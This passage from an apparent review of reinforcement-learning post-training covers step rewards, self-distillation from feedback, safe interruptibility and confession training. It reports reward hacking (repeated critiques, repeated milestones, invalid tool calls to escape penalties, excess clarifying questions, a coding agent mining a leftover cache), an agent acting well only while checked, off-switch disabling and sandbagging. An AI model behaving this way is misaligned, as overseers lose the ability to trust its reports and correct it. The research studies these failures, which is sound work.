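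An earlier version rewarded recall alone, and the judge learned to write too many critiques. With F1, the judge began to repeat identical critiques late in a long training run, and the critique reward rose while the reward for correct verdicts fell. Repetition can raise F1 enough to get the bonus. Suppose the human made two points, and the judge matched one and added one that was wrong. Precision and recall are both 0.5, so F1 is 0.5, just short of the required level. If the judge writes the matching point three times and the grader counts each copy, precision rises to 0.75 and F1 to 0.6, which is above that level. Wang and colleagues then instructed the grader to check for repeated arguments first.

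In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) report both the largest benefit from step rewards and another case of repetition. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single AIME problem, which is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy an equation. Before training, the model found the answer, 117, in 3.9 percent of attempts. Rewarding the final answer raised this to 10.2 percent, and giving partial credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92.2 percent.

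Clay and colleagues had a larger language model check each finished attempt for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The right answer earned 1. Later milestones were worth more so that the model being trained would not settle for easy partial credit and stop. Even so, they write that models trained on such rewards frequently repeat early steps known to earn credit. They subtracted 0.3 from attempts that went in circles without reaching the answer. They give no rate for the repetition, and since each milestone counted only once, a correct grader would have given no extra credit for repeated steps.

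The jump from 10 to 92 percent shows that step rewards can teach a solution the model almost never finds by itself. But Clay and colleagues wrote the milestones for this one problem, from its known solution, and tested the model on the same problem. A general scorer has to judge solutions that nobody has broken down in advance. The model also had to be able to produce the steps. In another version, the researchers first trained the model to avoid the correct answer. Partial credit then raised its average reward to about 0.6, the combined value of all five milestones, but the model never produced 117.

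### Letting a final check govern the step scores

*VeriGate*, by Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), uses step scores only when all of the solver's attempts at a problem fail, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. The solver makes eight attempts at each problem, and a program compares the final answers with the known one. If some attempts are right and others wrong, training uses ordinary GRPO and ignores the step scores. It also ignores them if all eight are right.

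Such groups are common with hard problems. A solver that succeeds once in twenty attempts fails all eight attempts in a group about 66 percent of the time. Agrawal and colleagues found that their smaller model earned no reward on 46 percent of the MATH training problems, and still earned none on 40 percent after one pass of ordinary training.

In an all-failed group, each step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The method calculates a step's advantage by subtracting the group's average credit and dividing by the standard deviation. Agrawal and colleagues prove that raising or scaling the credit of every step in the group equally has no effect on training. Padding can still affect training because it lengthens only some solutions. If a group contained only the four-step solution with scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 and its padded copy, the average credit would be 2.31.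 The wrong step would have a credit of 1.0 in the short version and 2.8 in the padded one, so padding would change its advantage before the division from −1.31 to +0.49. VeriGate therefore limits padding mainly through its gate, which turns the step scores off as soon as one attempt succeeds.

The results support this reading. The table gives the average accuracy of the model with 1.5 billion parameters over six mathematics benchmarks.

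| Reward in training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Final check only, ordinary GRPO | 24.8 |
| Final check only, a corrected form of GRPO | 26.6 |
| Product of the step scores, no final check | 10.0 |
| Product of the step scores, only when all attempts fail | 26.7 |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Adding the gate to the crude product method raised accuracy by almost 17 points, and VeriGate's finer step credit added about one more. Agrawal and colleagues report relative gains over ordinary GRPO, averaged across benchmarks, of about 20 percent for this model and 12 percent for one with 7 billion parameters. In percentage points, the gains are 3.0 and 1.6, and over two thirds of the smaller model's gain comes from one benchmark. Compared with the corrected form of GRPO, the smaller model gained only 1.2 points.

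To check for gaming, a second process reward model that had played no part in training also rated the solutions. The model trained on the product of the step scores averaged 0.51 with the scorer used in its training and 0.03 with the second one. VeriGate's model averaged 0.20 and 0.14, so its score depended less on the quirks of one scorer. But both models got under 2 percent of the final answers right in this comparison, so the claim that VeriGate's reasoning was better rests on the second scorer, which is also fallible.

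### Where step rewards have helped

The gains so far come from mathematics problems, where people already knew the right answer, and comparisons with human critiques, where people had written down good reasons. Scorers trained on human step labels have the best record, both for choosing among finished answers and, with the min-form, as a reward in training. Cheng and colleagues' results count against DeepSeek's view that learned step scores are unworkable in training, although their best model also used some final checks. Milestones written for a particular problem can help even more, but someone has to solve the problem first.

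General-purpose scorers did badly as the only reward, whether training used the last score, the lowest score or the product of the scores. They did help VeriGate as a fallback on problems the solver could not yet answer. These findings don't show whether step rewards help where they would be most valuable, on long agent tasks whose results take a lot of work to check. Agrawal and colleagues have yet to test tool use and long-term planning, among other areas, and a gate like theirs needs a reliable final check, which such tasks often lack.

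## Does written feedback at the point of error teach more than a score?

A step score can show where a solution went wrong, but not how to fix it. Written feedback can do both, and for code it takes almost no extra work to get, because a failed program usually produces an error message. Turning that feedback into changes to a model's weights is difficult. Several methods from 2026 do this with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own better-informed predictions. They have produced large gains on problems the model practised, but mixed and sometimes negative results on new ones.

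### Re-scoring an answer with the error message in view

Hübotter and colleagues call their method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. One round of training has four steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. The environment, such as a program that runs tests, returns feedback.
3. The model reads the question and the feedback together and goes back over its original answer without writing a new one. At each position, it calculates how likely every possible next token is now that it has the feedback.
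4. Training moves the predictions the model makes without feedback towards the re-scored ones.

Researchers call the model with the extra information the teacher and the model without it the student, although they are the same model. For a question x, an answer y and feedback f, training reduces the loss

L = Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_<t) )

where y_<t is the answer up to position t and π gives the probabilities of the next token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. Each training step adjusts only the student's side. Otherwise the model could also lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

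Reducing this loss amounts to reinforcement learning in which, unlike in GRPO, every possible token w has its own advantage at every position:

A_t(w) = log [ π(w | x, f, y_<t) / π(w | x, y_<t) ]

The advantage is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely, negative if it makes the token less likely, and zero if it makes no difference.

In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, the model is asked to write a short Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It writes `list(range(1, n + 1))` and receives the feedback "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so deleting the `+ 1` fixes the error. When the model re-scores its answer, the probabilities change mainly at the `+ 1` and stay almost the same elsewhere.

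Suppose that, after `range(1, n`, the model originally assigned a probability of 0.90 to `+ 1` and 0.08 to a closing bracket, and that the feedback changes these to 0.10 and 0.85. The advantage is then log(0.10/0.90), about −2.2, for `+ 1` and log(0.85/0.08), about +2.4, for the bracket. The model learns to write the bracket instead of `+ 1`, even though it has never produced a correct answer.

The example also shows the risk of training on feedback that may be wrong. Most people would take "from 1 to n" to include n, so the first answer was reasonable. But the loss doesn't check whether the feedback is right, so training moves the model towards whatever the feedback makes it predict.

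### What produced the gains on code

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on LiveCodeBench v6, which has 131 competition programming problems. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using half of each problem's tests, and evaluated it on all of them. The model's accuracy started at 27.9 percent. GRPO raised it to 41.2 percent and SDPO to 48.8 percent. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated attempts.

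Error messages account for only part of this. SDPO can also show the teacher another attempt at the same problem, if one passed. With error messages alone, the model reached 39.9 percent after 60 training steps, slightly below GRPO's final result. With successful attempts alone it reached 42.6 percent, and with both it reached 48.3 percent, so the error messages added almost six points to what the solutions achieved.

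The token-by-token advantages also helped. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged them into a single number for each attempt, SDPO still did better than GRPO, but not as well as the full method. The gain was larger for bigger models, which are better at finding their own mistakes from feedback. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from an older family did worse with SDPO than with GRPO.

SDPO can also work on one hard question at a time, updating the weights after each failed attempt. Hübotter and colleagues chose questions on which 64 ordinary attempts would find a solution less than 3 percent of the time. To have the same chance of finding a solution, SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling or a conversation that included the earlier feedback. The only goal here is to solve the question being attempted, so it doesn't matter whether the model improves at others.

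### Training on the corrected second answer

Another approach has the model write a second answer after receiving a critique of its first. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies critiques that are available in training but not when people use the model. A model that only practises revising may get better at using critiques without getting better at first answers.

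The self-distillation method RLTF-SD takes the answer the model wrote after reading a critique and trains the model to give that answer when shown only the original question. Unlike SDPO, it scores the revised answer with a reward. The advantage is the second answer's reward minus the average reward of the first answers. Suppose one of four first answers is right and all four second answers are right. Each second answer then has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the average reward of the second answers were subtracted instead, each advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from a critique that worked every time.

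A second method, RLTF-FM, trains the model to predict the critique as well as to earn rewards. This is useful when success is rare. A model that solves one problem in a thousand needs about a thousand attempts to produce one success, but every failed attempt comes with a critique.

The table gives the accuracy of first answers, without a critique, for a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | GRPO with a critique and second try (%) | RLTF-SD (%) | RLTF-FM (%) |
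|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

The gains were very large on the puzzles, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, but only a few points in mathematics, where the test and training problems came from different collections. In these four tests, the second try did not improve first answers unless the model also trained on the correction. But in another puzzle, it raised first-answer accuracy from 12.5 to 95.0 percent without distillation.

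Song and colleagues tested whether the content of the critiques mattered by replacing each one with a sentence that said only whether the answer was correct. RLTF-SD then did clearly worse on both the logic puzzles and MATH500. But the critic was a much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, so its critiques could supply knowledge that the learner lacked. These results show how much a model can learn from a good critic, but they don't measure how much it can teach itself.

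### Composer 2.5: a hint at the faulty turn

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes using written feedback more selectively to train a commercial coding agent. One rollout can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens and hundreds of tool calls. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, it gets a "Tool not found" error and carries on, so the mistake barely affects the final reward.

During training, Cursor inserts a short hint just before the model's mistake. If the model calls the wrong tool, for example, the hint lists the available tools. With the hint in its context, the model gives the wrong tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. Cursor then trains the model towards these new probabilities without the hint, for that turn only. For the rest of the rollout, the model still trains on the ordinary reward. Cursor has also used such hints for coding style and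 communication. It separately trains on live user reactions.

Cursor does not compare models trained with and without the hints, so its post shows that a company considers the method worth using, but not how well it works. The hints also did not close loopholes in the main reward. In some training tasks, Composer had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a codebase, and Cursor rewarded it if the tests passed. In one case, Composer found a leftover type-checking cache and used it to work out a deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface.

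### Practised problems and new ones

SDPO's coding experiment has a design weakness. Hübotter and colleagues trained and evaluated the model on the same 131 problems, and only some of the tests were new. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the problems into two equal sets, trained models on one and tested them on both. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after 200 training steps.

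| Model | SDPO, practised problems with hidden tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

Most of the gain that the SDPO-trained models made on the visible tests carried over to hidden tests of the same problems, so the models were not gaming the visible tests. They had learned working solutions to those problems without getting better at programming in general. They also produced fewer distinct solutions to each problem than the models trained with GRPO. A developer who wants a generally capable model therefore has to test it on new held-out problems as well, because hidden tests of familiar problems are too weak a measure.

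Adhinarta and colleagues reproduced SDPO's lead over GRPO on practised problems at 80 steps, about where the original comparison ended. GRPO overtook SDPO after about 160 steps on both Qwen3 models, but not on Olmo.

Each model in this experiment practised on only about 65 problems, so a larger collection might have given SDPO a better chance. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) varied the number of mathematics problems and gave the teacher full solutions as extra information. SDPO quickly reached high training scores with up to 128 problems, but fell behind GRPO with 512. On new problems, SDPO reduced accuracy most when the training set was smallest, and even with about 14,000 problems the model ended below its starting accuracy. More problems therefore reduced the harm but did not remove it, at least when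 the teacher had full solutions.

SDPO also did badly when Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in one field and tested it in others. Training with SDPO on any one of four sciences lowered the model's average accuracy in other fields by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by about one point. Within the training field, the two methods ended almost level on average. Hübotter and colleagues had reported less forgetting with SDPO than with GRPO, based on three general benchmarks. Training length may partly explain the difference, since several scores in other fields peaked early in the SDPO runs and then declined.

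A further test used cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, −1 for the opposite) to compare the direction in which each method first moves the weights with the direction that would raise rewards on new coding problems. On Qwen3-8B, GRPO scored +0.12 and SDPO −0.17. SDPO scored +0.06 on Olmo, yet it lost the most accuracy there, so the direction of the first step is a poor guide to how a long run will end.

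### When the teacher already has the answer

Hübotter and colleagues described shorter answers as one of SDPO's benefits. On one chemistry question, a model trained with GRPO wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and got the answer wrong. The model trained with SDPO answered correctly in 764 tokens. In mathematics, though, expressing doubt in this way can be part of how a model finds an error.

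Kim and colleagues gave a model 100 problems it could sometimes solve and counted how often it used ten words that express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

| Information the model had | Correct | Average length (tokens) | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Question and final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Question and full solution, including the thinking | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

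A model that can see the solution writes confidently because it doesn't need to search for the answer. The student learns to imitate this confidence, even though it has to work without the solution. Kim and colleagues showed the effect by training a model on two kinds of correct answers, 800 of each. Training on answers written without help left its accuracy on the 2024 AIME about the same, going from 54.8 percent to 51.0. Training on answers written with the full solution in view cut it to 20.2 percent. SDPO lets the student write its own answers, but accuracy on the same test still fell by about 40 percent when its teacher had the full solution.

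To test whether losing doubt words causes harm, Kim and colleagues penalised those words during ordinary GRPO training, even in correct attempts. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. This is good evidence that suppressing doubt contributes to the decline under SDPO, but it probably isn't the whole cause.

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found the same pattern in models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They used on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), which is closely related to SDPO but gives the teacher a reference solution instead of an error message. All five models lost accuracy on competition mathematics, by up to 17 percent in relative terms, when they were allowed 32,000 tokens or more per answer. The original models benefited from the extra room to search, but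 the trained ones stopped early. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did about as well as before or better.

One comparison isolates the effect of giving the larger model the solution. A small model's average rose from 37.2 to 39.2 percent when it learned from a larger model that had only the question, but fell to 35.0 percent when the larger model also had the solution. The re-scored tokens show how this can happen. In an attempt that went on to reach the right answer, the small model wrote "but" to start reconsidering. The larger model with the solution gave that word a probability roughly 330,000 times lower than the small model did (an advantage of −12.7). The solution can't account for all of that gap, because the two are different models, but without it the larger model tended to favour such words. Kaur and colleagues report that the small model searched less and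 was less accurate, but they don't claim that the first caused the second.

Adhinarta and colleagues raise a separate doubt about whether the solution in OPSD teaches anything at all. In the original method, the teacher has the solution and also thinks at length, while the student answers directly. To separate the effect of the solution from that of the long thinking, they removed the solution or replaced it with one from an unrelated problem. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions when it answers directly. Before training, it was 19.3 percent.

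| Solution available to the teacher | Teacher thinks at length (%) | Teacher answers directly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| Solution to another problem | 33.2 | 19.1 |
| None | 44.6 | 20.4 |

The student gained a great deal from a teacher that thought at length and almost nothing from the reference solution. It had learned to write out its thinking even in the mode meant for direct answers. This weakens the usual explanation of OPSD's gains, but it doesn't show that error messages are useless. Unlike a reference solution, which comes with the problem, an error message depends on what the student wrote.

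### Why the results differ

The difference between a reference solution and a comment on the student's own attempt seems to explain much of the disagreement. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of research on self-distillation in mathematics, describes a direct comparison by Kara and Ersoy, whose critic copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. Training with these critiques beat training with the reference solution by 5.27 points and GRPO by 16.11. The teacher changed its predictions only at the errors when it saw the critique, but throughout the answer, including at correct steps, when it saw the reference solution.

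It is less clear whether showing the teacher less is always safer. Kaur and colleagues found that a final answer alone did less harm than a full solution. But in another comparison that Robert and Qader describe, a final answer gave worse results than no extra information (59.5 against 63.0 percent), while hints about the steps gave 71.3 percent. That experiment trained a weaker model from a stronger one, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that extra information is useful when it offers guidance the student could follow on its own, not simply when it is brief.

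Whether the student reasons at length in its training attempts also matters. Adhinarta and colleagues found that OPSD slightly improved Qwen3-8B when it was tested with thinking enabled, whereas Kaur and colleagues found that the same model got worse. The student answered directly during training in the first study but reasoned at length in the second. Kaur and colleagues tested this explanation on a smaller Qwen3 model, whose accuracy stayed at 59 percent after training without thinking but fell to 53 percent after training with thinking.

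Most of the mathematics results come from small tests. An AIME competition has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points, and Robert and Qader cite differences of up to 15 points between runs of the same model that differ only in random sampling. Averaging over many samples, as the main studies here did, reduces this noise. A gain or loss of one or two points still means little, but the losses on new problems and in other sciences are too large and consistent to dismiss.

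Written feedback can teach a model much more than a score when the model will see the same problem again or has a single problem to solve now. For new problems, the most promising evidence comes from critiques of the model's own mistakes, especially in RLTF-SD and RLTF-FM, which also kept a reward for correct answers. Kaur and colleagues suggest that Composer's short hints may avoid some of the harm that full solutions cause, because the hints reveal little and affect only one turn. Their experiments didn't test such hints or long agent tasks.

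## Can a correction go unpunished without becoming a loophole?

The hints that Cursor gives Composer during training suggest a better next step without reducing Composer's reward. Other corrections do reduce reward. A supervisor may stop a robot before it finishes a job that earns reward, or a training program may subtract points for an error. A system that loses reward whenever someone corrects it can earn more by avoiding correction, so designers have good reason to remove that penalty. But if a correction also protects the system from a bad score, the system can learn to seek correction.

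### Why a shutdown counts as a loss

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so the robot earns nothing. If each choice counts as one job, going outside is worth 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though carrying boxes in is the more important job.

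Removing the penalty for a correction is not enough to keep it from acting as a punishment. A robot that is shut down still loses the reward it was about to earn, which discourages it. It could also learn to disable its off switch to avoid the same loss.

Orseau and Armstrong propose treating the shutdown as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. The training data then look as if the robot had chosen to go back inside. They call a system safely interruptible if, despite many interruptions during training, it learns in the long run to act as well as possible on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again.

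Some learning methods already have this property. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table with a Q-value (the expected total reward) for each action in each situation. After an action, both methods move its Q-value towards the reward r plus the discounted value of the next situation s′, but they calculate that value differently:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a_next)

Q-learning's update formula uses the value of the best action available in the next state, s′, whatever the robot does there. Sarsa's uses the value of a_next, the action the robot actually takes, even if a person forced it. Once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and going back in is worth 0. With no discounting, Q-learning values going outside at 1 and keeps doing it. Sarsa averages over dry and rainy days, so it values going outside at 0.5 and prefers sorting. Orseau and Armstrong also give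 a modified method, Safe Sarsa, which replaces the forced action in the formula with one drawn from the robot's own policy. This brings the value of going outside back to 1.

The proofs for these two methods require the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, so the operator can't interrupt it with certainty from the start. The robot must also be able to get from any situation to any other, so the proofs don't cover irreversible accidents. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the same can easily be done for policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of keeping a table of values. GRPO and most other methods for training language models are policy-search methods.

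### Ignoring, avoiding or deceiving a supervisor

In the warehouse, the reward was correct and the shutdown was unrelated to the quality of the work. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) tests a case in which the supervisor steps in because the agent is exploiting a flaw in its reward. The agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality. In the simulation, completing the task properly earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3 respectively.

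When the agent enters reality, the supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the agent gets −3. One time in ten, the agent lands in the place it did not choose. The table shows what each method learned and the average reward, calculated from the rules. Each method's learned behavior was the same in all 100 training runs.

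| Method | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa (works like Safe Sarsa) | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes properly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that completed the task properly in both places would average 1.8. Q-learning never adapts to the supervisor, so the supervisor has to abort nearly every attempt. Ordinary Sarsa retreats to the simulation, where nobody intervenes. The evolution strategy, which searches for the policy with the highest total reward, finds one that behaves well during the check and exploits the flaw afterwards. Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning's result arguably preferable despite its low reward, because the supervisor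 can see that the reward is flawed.

Ignoring interventions can also be harmful. In one of two small grid games, the agent could disable an off switch that might stop it on the way to its target. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves would be random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy did the opposite. A method that ignores changes to its actions will ignore them whether they come from a supervisor or from the agent's own impairment. A designer can separate the two cases by recording the move the agent intended instead of the move it made. Q-learning then treats the random moves as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky.

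Orseau and Armstrong had attributed Sarsa's behaviour to on-policy learning, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it follows. Virtual Sarsa is also on-policy, yet it ignores the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt conclude that the behaviour depends on the exact objective a method satisfies. They did not test GRPO, but the evolution strategy is probably a better guide to it than Q-learning, because both GRPO and the evolution strategy work from the total reward of whole attempts.

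A safely interruptible system does not learn to avoid corrections, but it doesn't learn from them either. Safe interruptibility therefore suits emergency stops better than teaching. A correction meant to improve the system's work has to affect training, and the designer has to decide how to score the attempt that needed it.

### Composer's invalid tool calls

One option is to leave interrupted attempts out of training, but Orseau and Armstrong warned in a footnote that this would probably introduce a bias of its own. For example, if a supervisor always stops a robot just before it falls off a cliff, deleting those runs leaves only the ones that went well, which makes the cliff path look safe.

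Cursor met a version of this problem in the live training of Composer, which turns users' reactions into rewards. According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor runs each new version on its own test suites and releases it only if its scores have not dropped significantly. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time, and reported these changes for Composer 1.5:

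| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues do not report sample sizes or margins of error, so the two smaller changes are hard to interpret. The measures that showed those changes also resemble the user reactions that Composer trains on, so they are weaker evidence than a held-out measure would be.

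Composer learned to make invalid tool calls while Cursor was discarding the attempts that contained them, because a discarded attempt scored better than a likely failure. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1. With a 20 percent chance of success, an attempt that counts earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average, while a discarded attempt earns 0.

| Chance of success | Trying | Invalid call, discarded | Invalid call, counted as a failure |
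|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 80% | +0.6 | 0 | −1 |

Discarding broken calls from training makes an invalid call better than trying whenever the chance of success is below 50 percent, which explains why the behaviour appeared only on hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in training as negative examples, which corresponds to the last column. Trying is then the better option whenever the chance of success is above zero.

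### How an output can gain without any reward

A discarded attempt gives the model no learning signal of its own, so it may seem odd that training can make it more common. The formula that Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives for Cursor's code-completion model shows how this happens. In training, each sampled action a in situation s contributes

∇ log π(a | s) × R(s, a)

to the change in the weights. The first factor is the direction that makes the action more likely, and R is its reward. An action with a reward of 0 contributes nothing, just like one that the designer has removed from the data.

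Suppose that in 100 runs on the hard task, the model makes 90 real attempts and 10 invalid calls. Of the real attempts, 18 succeed and 72 fail. Training makes a real attempt more likely 18 times and less likely 72 times, and the invalid calls have no effect. But the probabilities of all outputs must add up to 1, so whatever probability the real attempts lose goes to the alternatives, including the invalid call, even if the model has no plan to escape punishment.

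Subtracting a baseline does not reliably close the loophole. If the baseline is an average over many different tasks, say 0.2, real attempts at the hard task have an average advantage of −0.8, while a discarded attempt still has no effect, as if it had scored exactly average. GRPO instead uses the average for the same task. If it calculates this average from only the attempts that were not discarded, their advantages add up to zero, and training does not discourage the initial decision to try. But once an attempt is going badly, continuing it still leads to below-average rewards, so an invalid call can become more likely at that point. Live users also usually send a request only once, so there is no group of attempts to compare.

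A similar problem may arise when designers drop attempts that exceed the maximum length from training, because a failing attempt can then avoid a low score by being too long. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites one group that found this made outputs grow too quickly. It cites another that found clearer and more accurate answers on short and medium tasks, but little benefit on the longest ones. Cursor saw no benefit in small experiments and kept the overlong attempts in training. The incentive could explain the growth in length that the first group found, but other causes are possible.

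### Clarifying questions and the price of not trying

Composer's second loophole, which involved no discarded data, arose because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Code it had not written could not lower its score, so Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. In the example above, a question is worth more (0) than an edit (−0.6).

Cursor could not fix this by counting every question as a failure, because a question is the right response to an ambiguous request. If each question lost Composer a full point, it would do better to guess. The problem was that the incentive to ask never reversed under the existing reward. Jackson and colleagues report that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had left the reward alone. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward to stabilise the rate, but the post doesn't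 describe the new formula.

Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, shows how an option with no penalty can be useful. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and can either display a suggestion or stay silent. In Jain's simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion's expected reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p). This is positive only when p is above 25 percent, so the model would lose expected reward by staying silent when acceptance is more likely than that.

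More generally, if success earns a, failure costs b and not trying earns c, trying pays when

p > (b + c) / (a + b)

With Composer's illustrative rewards of +1, −1 and 0, the threshold is 50 percent. Lowering the reward for asking a question to c = −0.7 would reduce the threshold to 15 percent, so a model with a 20 percent chance of success would make the edit. The designer still has to decide how much risk a user would accept.

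The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before for the same number of requests. The reduction therefore came almost entirely from suggestions users would have rejected.

Cursor has had to adjust other parts of Composer's reward in the same way. It penalises the model for creating to-do items and not finishing them, and occasionally adds rewards when new habits appear during training. At one stage, for example, the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments. Someone has to notice each habit before Cursor can correct it.

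### A separate reward for admitting a fault

A model that loses reward for admitting a fault has an incentive to hide it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that incentive. After the model has answered a user, it receives a further instruction to write a "confession", a report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

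Because the test and the admission are rewarded separately, a model that has cheated on the test keeps whatever reward it earned and can earn more by admitting the cheating. But the reward for the admission does not reinforce the cheating itself. Adding the two rewards together might reinforce it, because a model could then earn more reward by committing faults that are easy to admit.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare confessions to an anonymous tip line where the model can report itself. In their example, the model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task and a 50 percent chance of passing it by fooling the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. Even if a false confession also fools its judge half the time, an honest one earns more on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. The model can usually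 make an honest confession convincing by showing how it cheated.

If the judge accepts honest admissions 90 percent of the time, admitting is worth 0.9 and denying is worth 0.5. If the model also lost the point it had gained by cheating each time an admission was accepted, admitting would be worth 0, and the model would score higher by denying.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4 percent of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of its faults that it hid or missed was higher. If the model had misbehaved in 20 percent of cases, for example, it would have left 22 percent of its faults unconfessed.

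A more revealing experiment used a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. During training, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers, while the confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model confessed to nearly all its failures. This supports the argument that an admission can be easier to check than the work itself, at least when anyone can verify the fault by counting words.

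Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the instruction it had broken instead of expressing uncertainty. One exception was a test for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), in which the model was warned in its instructions that a score above 50 percent would prevent its release. After training, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly give the warning as its reason.

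The argument is weaker for faults that are hard to detect or explain. Suppose a judge would notice a subtle trick only 1 percent of the time but would misunderstand an honest account of it 5 percent of the time. If the model loses the same reward in either case, it does better to report a few minor faults and leave out the trick. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may honestly answer every question in the report and still miss problems that nobody thought to include.

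OpenAI describes the method as a small-scale proof of concept that reveals misbehaviour without preventing it. Most of the missed faults occurred when the model was confused or did not realise it had made a mistake, so confessions are least useful for the errors that the model most needs someone else to point out. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that using confessions to punish the behaviour they reveal could make them less effective, because such training favours dishonest models as well as well-behaved ones, since both would confess little.

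### Training the second try and leaving the first alone

A proposal from July 2025, called "add, don't replace", applies a similar separation to repairs. Suppose a monitor flags 5 percent of a model's actions. Training the model to avoid flags could lower that figure by teaching it to misbehave less or to hide its misbehaviour better. The proposal is to leave the first action alone and train a correction that follows it:

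1. The model acts, and the monitor flags the action.
2. An added instruction asks the model to try again without misbehaving.
3. The monitor scores the second try, and training changes the weights only on the basis of that try.

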